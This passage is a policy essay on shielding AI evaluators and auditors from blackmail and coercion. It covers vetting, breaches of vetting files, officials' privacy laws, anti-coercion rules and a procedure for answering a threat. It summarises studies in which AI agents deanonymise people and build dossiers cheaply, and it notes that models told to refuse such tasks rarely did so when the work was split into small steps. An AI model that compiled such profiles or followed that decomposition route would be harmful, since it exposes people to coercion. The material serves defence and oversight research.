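The organisation should give the assignment to someone else if the creditor has ties to the developer, or if the posts show a grudge that would make a reasonable reader doubt her conclusions. Owing money to an ordinary bank or having been rude at twenty-five is not a good enough reason to replace her.

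The decision is harder if somebody has already hinted at the account. Moving the evaluator protects the report from that threat, but it also lets a developer remove a strict evaluator with one anonymous email. If the organisation does move her, it should keep her pay and standing unchanged so that she isn't discouraged from mentioning the next hint, and choose an equally strict replacement so that the developer doesn't learn that hints work.

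The organisation does not need her passwords, private messages, medical records or sexual history, and it can assess the debt without collecting full bank statements. She can show the relevant posts on her own screen while the lawyer notes only whether they concern the developer. For government vetting, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists a separate directive on the use of publicly available social media information. It would be sensible for the organisation to limit itself to public information too.

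This approach depends on her honesty, since she could show the lawyer only the harmless posts. Investigators might find the rest by matching her writing style to old accounts, but they would then be gathering the material a coercer needs, and anyone who stole it would have leverage over her. A thief would gain much less from a short note recording that she disclosed a debt, that the creditor has no ties to the developer, and that the lawyer will ask again in six months. The lawyer needs to ask again because a debt can grow and a bank can sell it to someone else.

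### Privacy and lost candidates

Employers can easily overestimate the benefit of rejecting everyone with a secret. Suppose an evaluation organisation considers 200 candidates over several years, and 40 of them have a secret that could embarrass them. If hired, each of the 40 would have a 2% chance of eventually being threatened, and half of those threatened would give in and corrupt one report. If the organisation hired all 40, it could expect 0.4 corrupted reports (40 × 0.02 × 0.5). Rejecting them all would prevent those, but the organisation would turn away 100 candidates for each corrupted report avoided.

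Suppose the organisation instead promises fair treatment, and 30 of the 40 disclose their secrets. If disclosure cuts their chance of giving in to a threat from one half to one tenth, the expected number of corrupted reports falls to 0.16, with 0.06 from those who disclosed and 0.10 from those who did not. That is 60% of the benefit of rejection, without rejecting anyone. Rejection looks better if threats are common or if a single corrupted report could do enormous damage, as some people believe it could in frontier AI. Nobody has measured how often evaluators face threats, so the choice depends heavily on a guess about that rate.

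Vetting also shrinks the small pool of people who can evaluate the most advanced models, because it rejects some candidates and discourages others. Some people will not apply if they dislike the questions, just as able people in the bribe-and-threat model stay out of office to avoid attacks. They may include people with ordinary private lives who don't want a stranger to examine them.

Vetting burdens some people more than others, because a secret endangers people only if others would punish them for it. Someone from a conservative family may have more to hide than a colleague who has behaved the same way. An employer that rejects the first and hires the second is acting on the family's prejudice, much as agencies did when they dismissed gay employees.

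Telling an employer about relatives in an authoritarian country does nothing to protect those relatives. Under the American guideline on foreign influence, adjudicators can consider which country is involved and how close the ties are. An evaluation organisation could weigh the same factors for each assignment, and keep an employee with such relatives off work that the foreign government badly wants to influence while letting her do everything else.

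## Protecting the records that could be used as leverage

The lawyer's note about the evaluator's debt is only one of the records a coercer could use as leverage over her. Her bank, doctor and former employers hold others, and she controls almost none of them.

Records that could be used against regulators and auditors get out in several ways. Thieves break into computer systems, and insiders copy files. Courts order people to hand over documents in a lawsuit, a process called discovery. Public bodies often have to release records to anyone who files an information request. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, will sell a home address to almost anyone.

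| Record | Who usually holds it | How it is most likely to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting file | Employer or government agency | Theft, insiders |
| Medical records | Doctors, insurers | Theft, insiders |
| Financial records | Banks, credit agencies, tax offices | Theft, discovery, data brokers |
| Disciplinary records | Employers, professional bodies | Insiders, discovery, information requests |
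| Home address | Property registers, data brokers | Anyone can look it up or buy it |
| Private messages | Employers, messaging companies, every recipient | Discovery, recipients, monitoring of work devices |
| Draft findings | The evaluator's organisation, and the developer if it reviews drafts | Insiders, discovery, information requests |

Encryption helps against a thief but not against a court order, and locking a file away does little to stop a colleague who has the key. Destroying a record before anyone seeks it protects against all three, but the holder needs to set the destruction date in advance, because destroying documents once a lawsuit is likely can be an offence.

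Draft findings seldom embarrass the evaluator, but a company that sees them learns what will be published while it still has time to threaten her. Drafts are also the best evidence that somebody later softened a finding. An organisation should therefore restrict access to them before publication and keep them long after it has deleted personal material.

### The theft from the US personnel office

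The best-known theft of vetting files was from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran background investigations for much of the federal government. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) describes four thefts. The hackers first took manuals and possibly other, unidentified data. They copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014, took 4.2 million personnel records that December, and took 5.6 million people's fingerprints in March 2015, less than a month before OPM noticed.

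The background files covered 21.5 million people. According to Dark Reading's *OPM*, 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were spouses or other members of the applicants' households. The files contained Social Security numbers and details of people's homes, jobs, families, health and finances, and some included what investigators had learned in interviews. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) quotes a former senior National Security Agency official who called the data "crown-jewels material".

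The thieves therefore obtained much of the information that American adjudicators use to judge whether someone is open to pressure. Little is publicly known about what they did with it. Nextgov describes the thefts as part of a suspected spying operation, and James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015. In 2018 the Justice Department linked a loan fraud to the breach, but later said it had done so prematurely.

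No one is publicly known to have used the files to blackmail an official, though a successful attempt would probably stay hidden. A spy service could also use the files to find employees with debts and offer them money. This may be more likely than blackmail, because money has motivated known American spies much more often than coercion has.

### What OPM could have done differently

A congressional committee concluded in 2016 that OPM could have prevented the breach. Its recommendations included using Social Security numbers less, according to EPIC's *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016). The same idea applies to records on the 1.8 million household members. A vetter may need to record whether an applicant lives with someone who works for the developer, but she does not need that person's identity number to do so.

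OPM also made its files too easy to reach. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* quotes the committee's complaint that OPM had failed to use strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, despite years of warnings from its inspector general. The committee recommended a "zero trust" approach, in which a system checks each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. A small evaluation organisation could let only two people open its vetting notes and keep a log of each access that neither can edit. The log would discourage both from looking without a reason and, after a theft, help show what the thief had opened.

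The breach affected nearly everyone OPM had investigated since 2000 and possibly some people investigated earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Second OPM hack sees 1.1M fingerprint records stolen*. Regular deletion would have reduced the number of people affected. For example, an organisation that vets 20 people a year and keeps every file will hold 500 files after 25 years. If it deletes each file after three years, a thief could steal only about 60.

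A good warning also tells each person which facts were stolen. If an inspector learns only that someone has stolen "personal information", she cannot tell whether a stranger who mentions her old debt has her file or is guessing. It can take time to establish what was stolen. OPM at first thought that the thieves had taken 1.1 million people's fingerprints, but raised the figure in September 2015 after it found archived records that it had not analysed (OPM, 2015).

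Another control is to file each note under a code number and keep the list of names somewhere else. A thief who gets only the notes then has to work out whom they describe. That used to take a skilled investigator, but language models can now do some of the work.

### Identifying people from what they say

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether removing names still protects people. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked AI models to name each person, in most cases with web search. The best five set-ups correctly named the person in 47–48% of the interviews.

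The next test applied stronger protection to 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person. After software masked names and similar details, at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Ordinary descriptions revealed who people were, such as a job mentioned together with a project and the years it took. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but doing so would make a vetting file useless.

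A code number would therefore protect a person's identity well in a note that says "has a debt, creditor has no ties to the developer", but poorly in a page about the failed bakery, the town it was in and the year it closed, since those details could identify them.

Real interviews have proved harder to deanonymise. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied the same method to all 1,250 and found verifiable evidence of identity for 53, about 4%. The true figure may be higher, because unverifiable correct guesses don't count, but most interviewees had apparently said too little to be identified. Scientists are easier to identify because they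 publish their work under their names.

### The price of opposition research

A coercer usually starts with an official's name and looks for something damaging about her, including anything she wrote under another name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this search and its reverse. They chose people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then checked whether AI models could match the accounts to the profiles again.

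In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from their name and employer. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who agreed to take part, and checked each fact by hand.

| Task | Result | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind an edited Hacker News profile (Lermen and colleagues) | 226 of 338 correct, 25 wrong, the rest unanswered | $1–$4 |
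| Find a named person's account among about 89,000 (Lermen and colleagues) | 45% found, with 1% of answers wrong | Not reported separately |
| Name the subject of a generated interview (Wen and Li, best five set-ups) | 47–48% | 41–258 seconds |
| Compile facts about a named researcher (Chen and colleagues, best accuracy) | About 96 facts, 93% of them accurate | Under $3 and 21 minutes |

Human experts given the last task found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all accurate. With the model in the table, the agent was no faster, but it found far more facts, and nobody had to pay an expert. In the second task, an older matching method without language models found 0.1% of the accounts at the same precision.

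These figures are probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked the two accounts, so they had little reason to hide clues. Lermen and colleagues also found that people who write more are much easier to identify. When they split film fans' Reddit comments into two profiles, they could match 3% of users who mentioned one film in both, but 48% of those who mentioned ten or more (with 10% of answers wrong). The evaluator who once ran an anonymous account mocking other researchers is in more danger of exposure if she posted every day than if she posted twice.

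At under $3 per dossier, a company could spend less than $600 to research 200 people who might one day inspect it. If it had to pay human investigators, it would be more likely to wait until an inspector had caused trouble. In the bribe-and-threat model, cheaper threats also make smaller favours worth pursuing.

But the saving is easy to exaggerate. Most of what Chen and colleagues found concerned people's achievements and online presence, which no one would pay to hide. The agent sometimes pieced together more sensitive information. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. Cheap research can help a coercer find something the target fears, but the coercer must still make a demand and risk prison.

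About one in ten of the names in the first Hacker News test was wrong, so a newspaper would need to check that an account belonged to the official before printing the story. A coercer can instead mention the account to her and watch how she reacts. Even if he has the wrong person, she may struggle to prove that she never wrote the posts.

Telling AI models to refuse such requests has not worked well. When Chen and colleagues instructed models to refuse privacy-related tasks, they almost never did if the work came in small, routine steps. A more promising defence is for people to run the search on themselves. Some volunteers in the same study used their results to get the original pages removed. An evaluation organisation could pay for such a search before an assignment, as long as the results go only to the person concerned.

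### Laws that hide officials' addresses

A home address makes a threat of violence more believable, though it rarely embarrasses anyone. In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer went online and found the address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. He went to her home, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that year, and more than a dozen other states have similar laws. Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022.

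The federal act protects current and retired federal judges and their close families. It bars data brokers from knowingly selling these people's addresses and other personal details, and it lets the judges and their families demand that websites remove them. New Jersey's law covers police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). Anyone covered can ask a business to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished telephone number. Mondaq's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In* reports that a data broker has ten days to comply or face a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

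Auditors and AI evaluators qualify under neither law unless a close relative does. Most regulators don't qualify either. A separate New Jersey law, in force since June 2026, bans sales of sensitive data and may help some of them. But Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that the state has postponed data broker registration until spring and will consider complaints that the ban is unclear.

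Daniel's Law may not survive in court, because it punishes people for publishing true information. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that sends removal requests for tens of thousands of officials, has filed hundreds of lawsuits against businesses that allegedly ignored the requests. The data brokers responded that the law violates the First Amendment right to free speech. A federal district court rejected that argument, and the brokers appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Three of its judges heard the case in July 2025, according to *Argument on Daniel’s Law Centers on the Challenge of Balancing Privacy Concerns* (Collins, 2025).

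The Third Circuit then asked New Jersey's Supreme Court whether a broker has to be at fault to be liable. In August 2026 the state court unanimously answered no. This makes it easier for officials to win, but Ronald Chen, a law professor quoted by Mondaq, thinks it also makes the Third Circuit more likely to strike the law down. The appeals court was still considering that question on 18 September, when it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the cases (Baranauckas, 2026, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*).

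In October another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, explains that the judges thought it restricted speech based on its subject and made data brokers liable in too many situations. One problem was that officials could sue a business without first telling it to stop. New Jersey's officials have to ask first, which gives its law a better chance in the Third Circuit, but that court could still object that businesses can be liable for an honest mistake.

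Adding auditors and AI evaluators to such a law would restrict more speech, and courts might demand evidence that these groups face similar danger. For now, it would be simpler for their employers to pay a service to ask data brokers to remove their personal information, though brokers could ignore requests they have no legal duty to honor.

Hiding addresses can also conceal conflicts of interest from the public. An address can reveal that an evaluator lives with one of the developer's employees, or that an inspector bought her house from a company she inspects. Anyone whose address is hidden should therefore have to declare such ties separately, so that the public can learn about them without learning the address.

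### When opening the files removes the leverage

Files that everyone can read are useless for blackmail. After the fall of communism, several European countries had to decide whether to open their secret police archives, which named informers who had since gone into politics. Nalepa and Sonin (2022), in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, ask why governments often kept such files closed. *Kompromat* is a Russian word for compromising material held for political use.

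The model has an incumbent, a challenger, voters and a blackmailer from the old security service. The incumbent has nothing to hide. The challenger may be a moderate or an extremist, and he may also have been an informer. The blackmailer wants extreme policies and has the challenger's file, if there is one. If a challenger who was an informer wins and chooses a moderate policy, the blackmailer publishes the file and voters remove him. He therefore chooses the extreme policy whatever his own views, and voters can't tell whether he is an extremist or a blackmailed moderate.

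The blackmailer's threat is believable because he gains from carrying it out. The exposed politician's replacement may be a real extremist. A company could similarly gain from exposing a strict inspector, because her replacement may be milder. It therefore has a reason to publish even if it will never deal with her again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters lose 2 under a moderate policy and 10 under an extreme one, and that three in four challengers are moderates. If the files are open, no compromised challenger can stand, and voters expect to lose 4 by electing the challenger (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). If the files are closed and 40% of challengers are compromised, the chance of a moderate policy falls from 75% to 45% (0.75 × 0.6), and the expected loss rises to 6.4 (0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 10).

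If the incumbent's own policy lowers voters' payoff by 5, she loses the election when the files are open and wins when they are closed. She therefore keeps them closed, although she has no secrets and voters would be better off with them open. If fewer than one challenger in six were compromised, the challenger would win either way and closing the files would not help the incumbent. Nalepa and Sonin conclude that the countries that most need openness are the least likely to get it. Their evidence from post-communist Europe fits this, but only 14 electoral terms met the model's conditions.

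Opening an archive also does nothing about files that are missing from it. Nalepa and Sonin describe how Polish secret police officers copied or stole files as insurance for their future. In 1996 the interior minister estimated that about a third of the 25,000 retired officers held compromising material. Opening the archive would make an officer's copy useless as a threat if the original was still there, but not if he had taken the only copy.

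The model assumes that voters have good reason to care about everything in the files. An evaluator's records are more mixed, and much of what they contain would concern her health or marriage. Publishing them all would remove the leverage, but it would also inflict the harm that a coercer threatens. The dismissals of gay employees show what can happen when an institution treats every secret as relevant to the job.

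It makes more sense to divide the records by whether they bear on the auditor's work. Her old shareholding in another client, her job talks with the company she is auditing and any proven misconduct in earlier audits should be made public, or at least disclosed to her professional body. Disclosure does her some harm, but it protects readers of the accounts and leaves the company with less to threaten her with. An ordinary debt or an affair with somebody unconnected to the company should stay private.

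Some records, such as an unproven complaint about an earlier audit, are hard to classify as public or private. Publishing the complaint could ruin the auditor over a false accusation, but hiding it could protect someone who falsifies accounts. An independent reviewer could investigate the complaint and publish it only if the evidence supports it. The review should be quick, because the company would still have some leverage over the auditor until it ended.

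Someone without a stake in the outcome should decide which records are public. A developer facing a harsh report may prefer vague doubts about the evaluator to a clear statement of her ties. The evaluator's organisation may want to hide a tie that would embarrass it. Both would find it harder to manipulate a rule that an outside body wrote before anyone knew whose records it would affect.

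## Legal bans, immunity and procedures for handling a threat

Deleting files and restricting access don't help with material a coercer already has. The target then needs a law that punishes the threat, someone to pay her lawyers if the threat is a lawsuit, and a plan for responding when the threat arrives. Financial auditing has rules that cover part of this.

### The accountants' code

The code of ethics from IESBA (2025), the international standards board for accountants, names five kinds of threat to an accountant's work. One is the intimidation threat, the risk that "actual or perceived pressures" will deter her from acting objectively. "Threat" here means a danger to her judgement, whether or not anyone has said anything menacing, so it covers an auditor who is nervous because of how a client treated her predecessor.

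In one of the code's examples, an accountant has accepted a significant gift from a client and now faces a threat to make it public. In others, she faces dismissal over a professional disagreement, or learns that she will lose a planned promotion unless she agrees to an improper accounting treatment.

The code requires the auditor to ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would think she could still do her duty. If not, she must remove the circumstances that create the threat, apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. In the gift example, she can't undo having accepted the gift, but another firm could redo part of the audit. Of the code's six general examples of safeguards, this is the only one that mentions intimidation, and it makes sense here because the second firm has no gift to hide. Leaving the audit is a worse answer because the client may have wanted to get rid of her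 anyway, though IESBA accepts that sometimes nothing else will work.

An accountant whose duties conflict can consult colleagues, the client's board, a professional body, a regulator or a lawyer, anonymously if necessary. The code encourages her to write down what happened, whom she spoke to and what she decided. Her duty of confidentiality has exceptions, including one for protecting her professional interests in legal proceedings.

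The code's weakness is that it relies on the person being threatened. It requires her to have the strength of character to act properly even if she may suffer for it. That standard is fair, but the code gives her little help in meeting it. The code also binds only accountants, including those who work for the client, so it does not cover a chief executive who is not an accountant.

### The American ban on coercing auditors

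US law also puts a duty on the company being audited. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules against improper influence on auditors. The SEC expanded its Rule 13b2-2, which now forbids a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor of accounts that the company must file with the SEC.

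The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), which explains the rule, gives six examples of conduct that could break it:

- offering bribes or other financial incentives, including a future job or contracts for other work;
- giving the auditor an inaccurate or misleading legal analysis;
- cancelling the auditor's contracts, or threatening to, because she objects to the company's accounting;
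- trying to have a partner removed from the audit for the same reason;
- blackmail;
- physical threats.

These examples are not in the rule itself, because most people who commented on the question asked the SEC to leave them out.

The rule applies even if the auditor resists the pressure. The SEC only has to show that the person knew, or should have known, that the pressure could make the accounts materially misleading if it worked. Prosecuting failed attempts is useful because the documented cases suggest they are the most likely to come to light. The word "fraudulently" applies only to "influence", so the SEC doesn't have to show that someone who coerced an auditor also meant to defraud anyone.

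People can act under an executive's direction without working for him. The SEC mentions customers, suppliers, lawyers and other partners at the auditor's own firm, so the rule would presumably also cover a private investigator whom an executive hired to threaten the auditor. The ban begins while the company is negotiating the auditor's appointment, and it can also apply after the audit, when she is deciding whether to withdraw an old report.

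Companies often have good reasons to change auditors, and the SEC accepts that doing so is not a breach in itself. It is a breach when an executive uses the cancellation of an auditor's engagement to influence the audit improperly. This is close to the conditional-demand test and, as with that test, the link between the cancellation and the audit is hard to prove when nobody has stated it.

The SEC declined to extend the rule to internal auditors, so it does not protect the people in Rittenberg and Miller's survey, many of whom had been ordered to change findings. The rule also applies only if the accounts become misleading. A company that blackmails a hostile auditor into approving sound accounts may not break it, though the company could still break an ordinary blackmail law.

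An auditor cannot sue under the rule, because the U.S. Code gives the SEC sole authority to enforce it in civil proceedings. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2003) lists cease-and-desist orders and injunctions among the possible sanctions.

Two recent cases under the rule concern alleged lies. WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Charges Against Director and Former Executive Officers* (2022) describes a suit against three people accused of misleading their company's auditors about possible losses from a government investigation. King & Spalding's *SEC Files Civil Enforcement Action Alleging Former Public Company CFO Lied* (2025) covers a suit against Glen Leibowitz, former finance chief of Acreage Holdings. The SEC alleges that he moved about $4.2 million into the company to raise its year-end cash balance, on the understanding that the company would send the money back.

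Lies are probably easier to prove than blackmail. Investigators can compare a false statement with the company's records, but a blackmailed auditor may be the only witness. If she gave in, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. These cases show that the SEC uses the rule, but they provide little evidence that it deters threats.

### Immunity and the quality of the courts

A rule prohibits people from threatening auditors. Public officials sometimes have immunity from certain legal cases instead. This immunity can be as narrow as protection from libel suits over speeches in parliament or as broad as protection from criminal charges.

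In an extension of their bribe-and-threat model, Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the group threatens an official with a false legal accusation. Immunity protects an honest official from such accusations, but it also protects a corrupt one from true accusations. Let i be the degree of immunity, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let θ measure how good the courts are. Without immunity, the courts catch a share θ of officials who take bribes and throw out the same share of false accusations. An official who is caught loses both her wage w and the bribe b. Taking the bribe also has a moral cost m, whether or not anyone finds out. If she accepts, she can expect

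(w + b) × [1 − θ(1 − i)] − m

and if she refuses, she can expect

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p

where p is the harm from a false accusation that the courts do not throw out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 20 and m and p are both 10. The smallest bribe she would accept is the one that makes the two expressions equal, so a larger minimum means she is harder to corrupt.

| Courts | No protection | False accusations do half the harm | Complete immunity |
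|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.1) | 3.3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Good (θ = 0.6) | 45 | 50 | 10 |

With weak courts, immunity triples the bribe the group has to offer, because it removes the official's main fear, a false accusation. With good courts, it cuts the bribe by more than three quarters, because she no longer risks conviction for taking it. For a given threat, immunity helps when θ is below p ÷ (w + m + p), which is 0.25 here. If the harm from a false accusation (p) were 30, this threshold would rise to 0.5.

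Immunity can also attract better officials, because able people have less to fear from holding office. But Dal Bó and colleagues find that in a country with good courts, it may also make corruption more frequent.

The model uses one number for both how reliably courts clear innocent officials and how quickly they do it. A court may be good at clearing innocent officials but take six years, and the official suffers throughout. In the model, such an accusation does no harm because the court eventually dismisses it. Immunity could therefore be more useful than the model implies in countries whose courts are fair but slow. It doesn't protect against exposure, though, because a coercer can publish a file without going to court.

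### Argentina in 2002

Argentina's economy collapsed in the early 2000s, and its central bank had to make decisions that hurt commercial banks. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, the country's weak courts made it easy for those banks to take legal action against the officials who regulated them. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund made legal immunity for the central bank's president and directors a key request in its negotiations with Argentina.

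The bank's new president, Mario Blejer, publicly asked for immunity. He argued in part that distinguished professionals were reluctant to fill two empty seats on the bank's board. Congress rejected the proposal, and Blejer resigned.

This fits the model well, including its prediction that legal threats keep able people out of office. Dal Bó and colleagues also cite the economists Douglas Gale and Xavier Vives, who described the same problem in 2002. Gale and Vives wrote that a supervisor without legal protection may let a bank keep operating, or even help it, although she knows it has serious problems.

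The case is weaker evidence that banks coerced anyone. Dal Bó and colleagues don't describe a bank offering to drop a suit in return for a decision, and in a banking crisis some of the suits may have been justified. Congress also had a reasonable argument for refusing immunity, which would have protected a director who had favoured one bank over another. Whether that risk outweighed the benefit depends on how bad the courts were, which is the first question to ask under the model.

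### Paying for the official's defence

If an official is immune, someone with a valid claim against her has no remedy. Indemnity avoids this problem because the case goes ahead, but someone else, usually the official's employer, covers what she loses. An employer can also pay her lawyers during the case. In the table above, a paid defence that halved the harm from false accusations would make the official harder to corrupt whether the courts were weak or good, which complete immunity does not do.

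An indemnity may not protect an evaluator if it pays only after the case ends. Suppose a company sues her over a report. Defending the case would cost $300,000 over two years, and she has a one in ten chance of losing and owing $1 million. An indemnity that pays everything at the end would reduce her expected loss from $400,000 to nothing, but she would first have to find $300,000. If she cannot, she may have to settle and withdraw the report. If someone instead paid her defence costs as they arose, without an indemnity, she could fight the case but would still have an expected loss of $100,000.

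Laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, can make it more expensive for the company to sue, which neither arrangement does. They typically let a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit over her public statements, and some make the losing claimant pay her legal costs. If the court dismissed the suit above after she had spent $40,000 and ordered the company to repay her, she would lose some months and the company would pay both sides' legal costs. In the bribe-and-threat model, this raises the cost of punishing officials, which makes small favours less worth pursuing.

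These laws would help less if the company sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because it could argue that the case is about a contract, not her opinions. They also shouldn't stop every suit, since evaluators can defame companies. The evaluator's employer faces a similar problem when it promises to pay for her defence. Paying whatever she did would protect an evaluator who invented a result, but if the employer can stop paying as soon as it suspects her, the company can cut off her defence with a convincing accusation. A reasonable compromise is to pay until a court's final judgment and recover the money if the court finds that she lied.

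An organisation's promise to pay an auditor's costs is useful only if it has the money to do so. A small nonprofit may need insurance, and money from the developer's investors would be a poor substitute. Even the best cover does not give the auditor back the time she loses to a legal case or keep her private messages out of the evidence.

### A threat three weeks before publication

The evaluator with the old anonymous account is working inside an AI developer, and her organisation has promised to publish her report on 1 March. She told her organisation's outside lawyer about the account before she started. On 8 February she receives an unsigned email with screenshots of her posts. The sender writes that nobody else needs to see them if the section on monitoring "strikes a fairer tone".

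The accountants' code supports the advice to consult someone and keep a record. The rest of the procedure below follows from the formal models and common sense, so an organisation should rehearse it before relying on it.

1. **She preserves the message.** She saves the original email with its technical details, and a dated copy of her draft. If someone had hinted at the posts over lunch, she would write down the exact words that day. She keeps the copies off any computer that the developer issued. The email proves the conditional demand, and the old draft will show whether her findings changed after it.

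2. **She tells a named second person the same day.** This is the lawyer, with a deputy in case the lawyer is away or has a conflict of interest. Her organisation chose them in advance, so she doesn't have to decide whom to trust while she is frightened. Telling the lawyer ends her isolation and takes away the coercer's hope that she will settle the matter alone.

3. **She does not reply.** The sender may be guessing that she wrote the posts, and an angry denial could confirm it. A reply would also start a negotiation, which he needs if he is to learn what she fears and agree on terms. If the police want her to answer, she does so under their guidance.

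4. **Her organisation moves or shares the decision.** Two colleagues who have no connection with the account take over the monitoring section, or another organisation checks it. She can still explain her evidence to them. The coercer can still hurt her, but she can no longer give him what he asked for.

5. **The lawyer informs the authorities.** That means the police and, unless the police object, the developer's board, since the sender may be one employee acting without approval. An investigation makes it riskier for him to carry out the threat or try it on somebody else.

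6. **The organisation publishes on 1 March.** Keeping to the date denies the coercer a delay, which may be worth as much to him as a milder finding. After publication he can no longer get the change he demanded, so he has less reason to release the posts, although he might still do it out of spite or to frighten the next evaluator. If the colleagues find a real mistake, they correct it and record why.

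None of this guarantees that the posts will stay private. If they come out, the organisation can truthfully say that she disclosed them before the assignment and that other people made the final decision on the monitoring section. It should also keep paying her and help her deal with the publicity.

A hinted threat is harder to handle than an explicit one in an email. If a manager at the developer remarks to an evaluator that "the internet has a long memory", he may mean nothing by it, and the police are unlikely to be interested. She can still write the remark down, tell the lawyer and let colleagues check the relevant section of her report, because none of these steps requires proof of what he meant. The lawyer may also have received similar reports from other evaluators, which would make an innocent explanation less likely.

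### What joint decisions cost

Sharing a decision helps only if the voting rule is right. Suppose three people must decide whether to soften a finding, and the coercer threatens all of them. Each has a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If the finding contains a mistake, each has a 90% chance of recognising it.

| Who must agree to soften the finding | Chance that threats succeed | Chance that a genuine mistake stays in |
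|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 3% | 27% |

Requiring all three to agree gives strong protection against threats, but it leaves more than a quarter of genuine mistakes in the report, which is unfair to the developer. A majority vote corrects mistakes well but seems to give disappointing protection against threats. It protects better if the coercer has material on only one person, because that person's vote alone is not enough.

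The worst rule lets any single member block a finding. The coercer then needs only one of the three members to give in, and his chance of success rises to 66%. An organisation that asks every panel member to approve the final text may have adopted this rule without noticing.

Joint decisions also take up scarce experts' time. If a report has ten proposed changes and each takes four hours to check, three reviewers spend 120 hours instead of the 40 that one would spend. Each extra reviewer is another person who could leak the draft or receive a threat. A panel therefore makes sense only for changes that weaken an important finding and for anything that a threatened evaluator was deciding. For those changes, a majority vote is a sensible default, with unanimity required only when someone has already made a threat.

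### Audit laws and safe harbours for AI evaluators

Some rules now cover independent evaluation of frontier AI. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, from January 2028 the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance each year and publish a summary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

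A duty to commission audits weakens a developer's threat to withdraw an auditor's access, because the developer would then have to find another auditor, whereas under a voluntary arrangement it could go without one. But the duty alone does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a milder one, or compensate the strict auditor for lost income. A summary of the audit can also leave out the finding that caused the dispute.

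Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", as quoted by MINT Research. An outside body would choose the auditor, so a developer could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. He has also raised the idea of a fund that the whole industry pays into. His own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models.

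*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Developers would be able to correct factual errors in a report without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which could remove an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

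Such a body would give a threatened evaluator somewhere to report. But a developer could also threaten to file a complaint against her there unless she changed a finding. The body could reduce that risk by reviewing complaints quickly and asking when the developer first learned of the alleged misconduct. A complaint that a developer held back for a year and filed the week after a harsh report deserves some suspicion, though it may still be true.

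Evaluators who work without a developer's invitation have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none of the developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Their terms of service prohibited much safety research, so a researcher who tried to make a model misbehave risked losing her account or being sued. Companies sometimes suspended people who had reported flaws. The review dates from early 2024, so some policies may have changed since.

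"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes a safe harbour, a promise by AI companies not to punish researchers who follow certain rules when testing their systems. Software companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection in AI.

A safe harbour, like immunity, can be too broad, and it would then protect a person who stole a model and called it research. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to limit it to good-faith work by auditors who follow established best practices, and to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. This is sensible, but people could still dispute whether an evaluator followed the practices. If the developer decides that, it can threaten to find a breach, and outsiders may be unable to check the accusation, as in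 the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI. A court or an independent body should decide instead.

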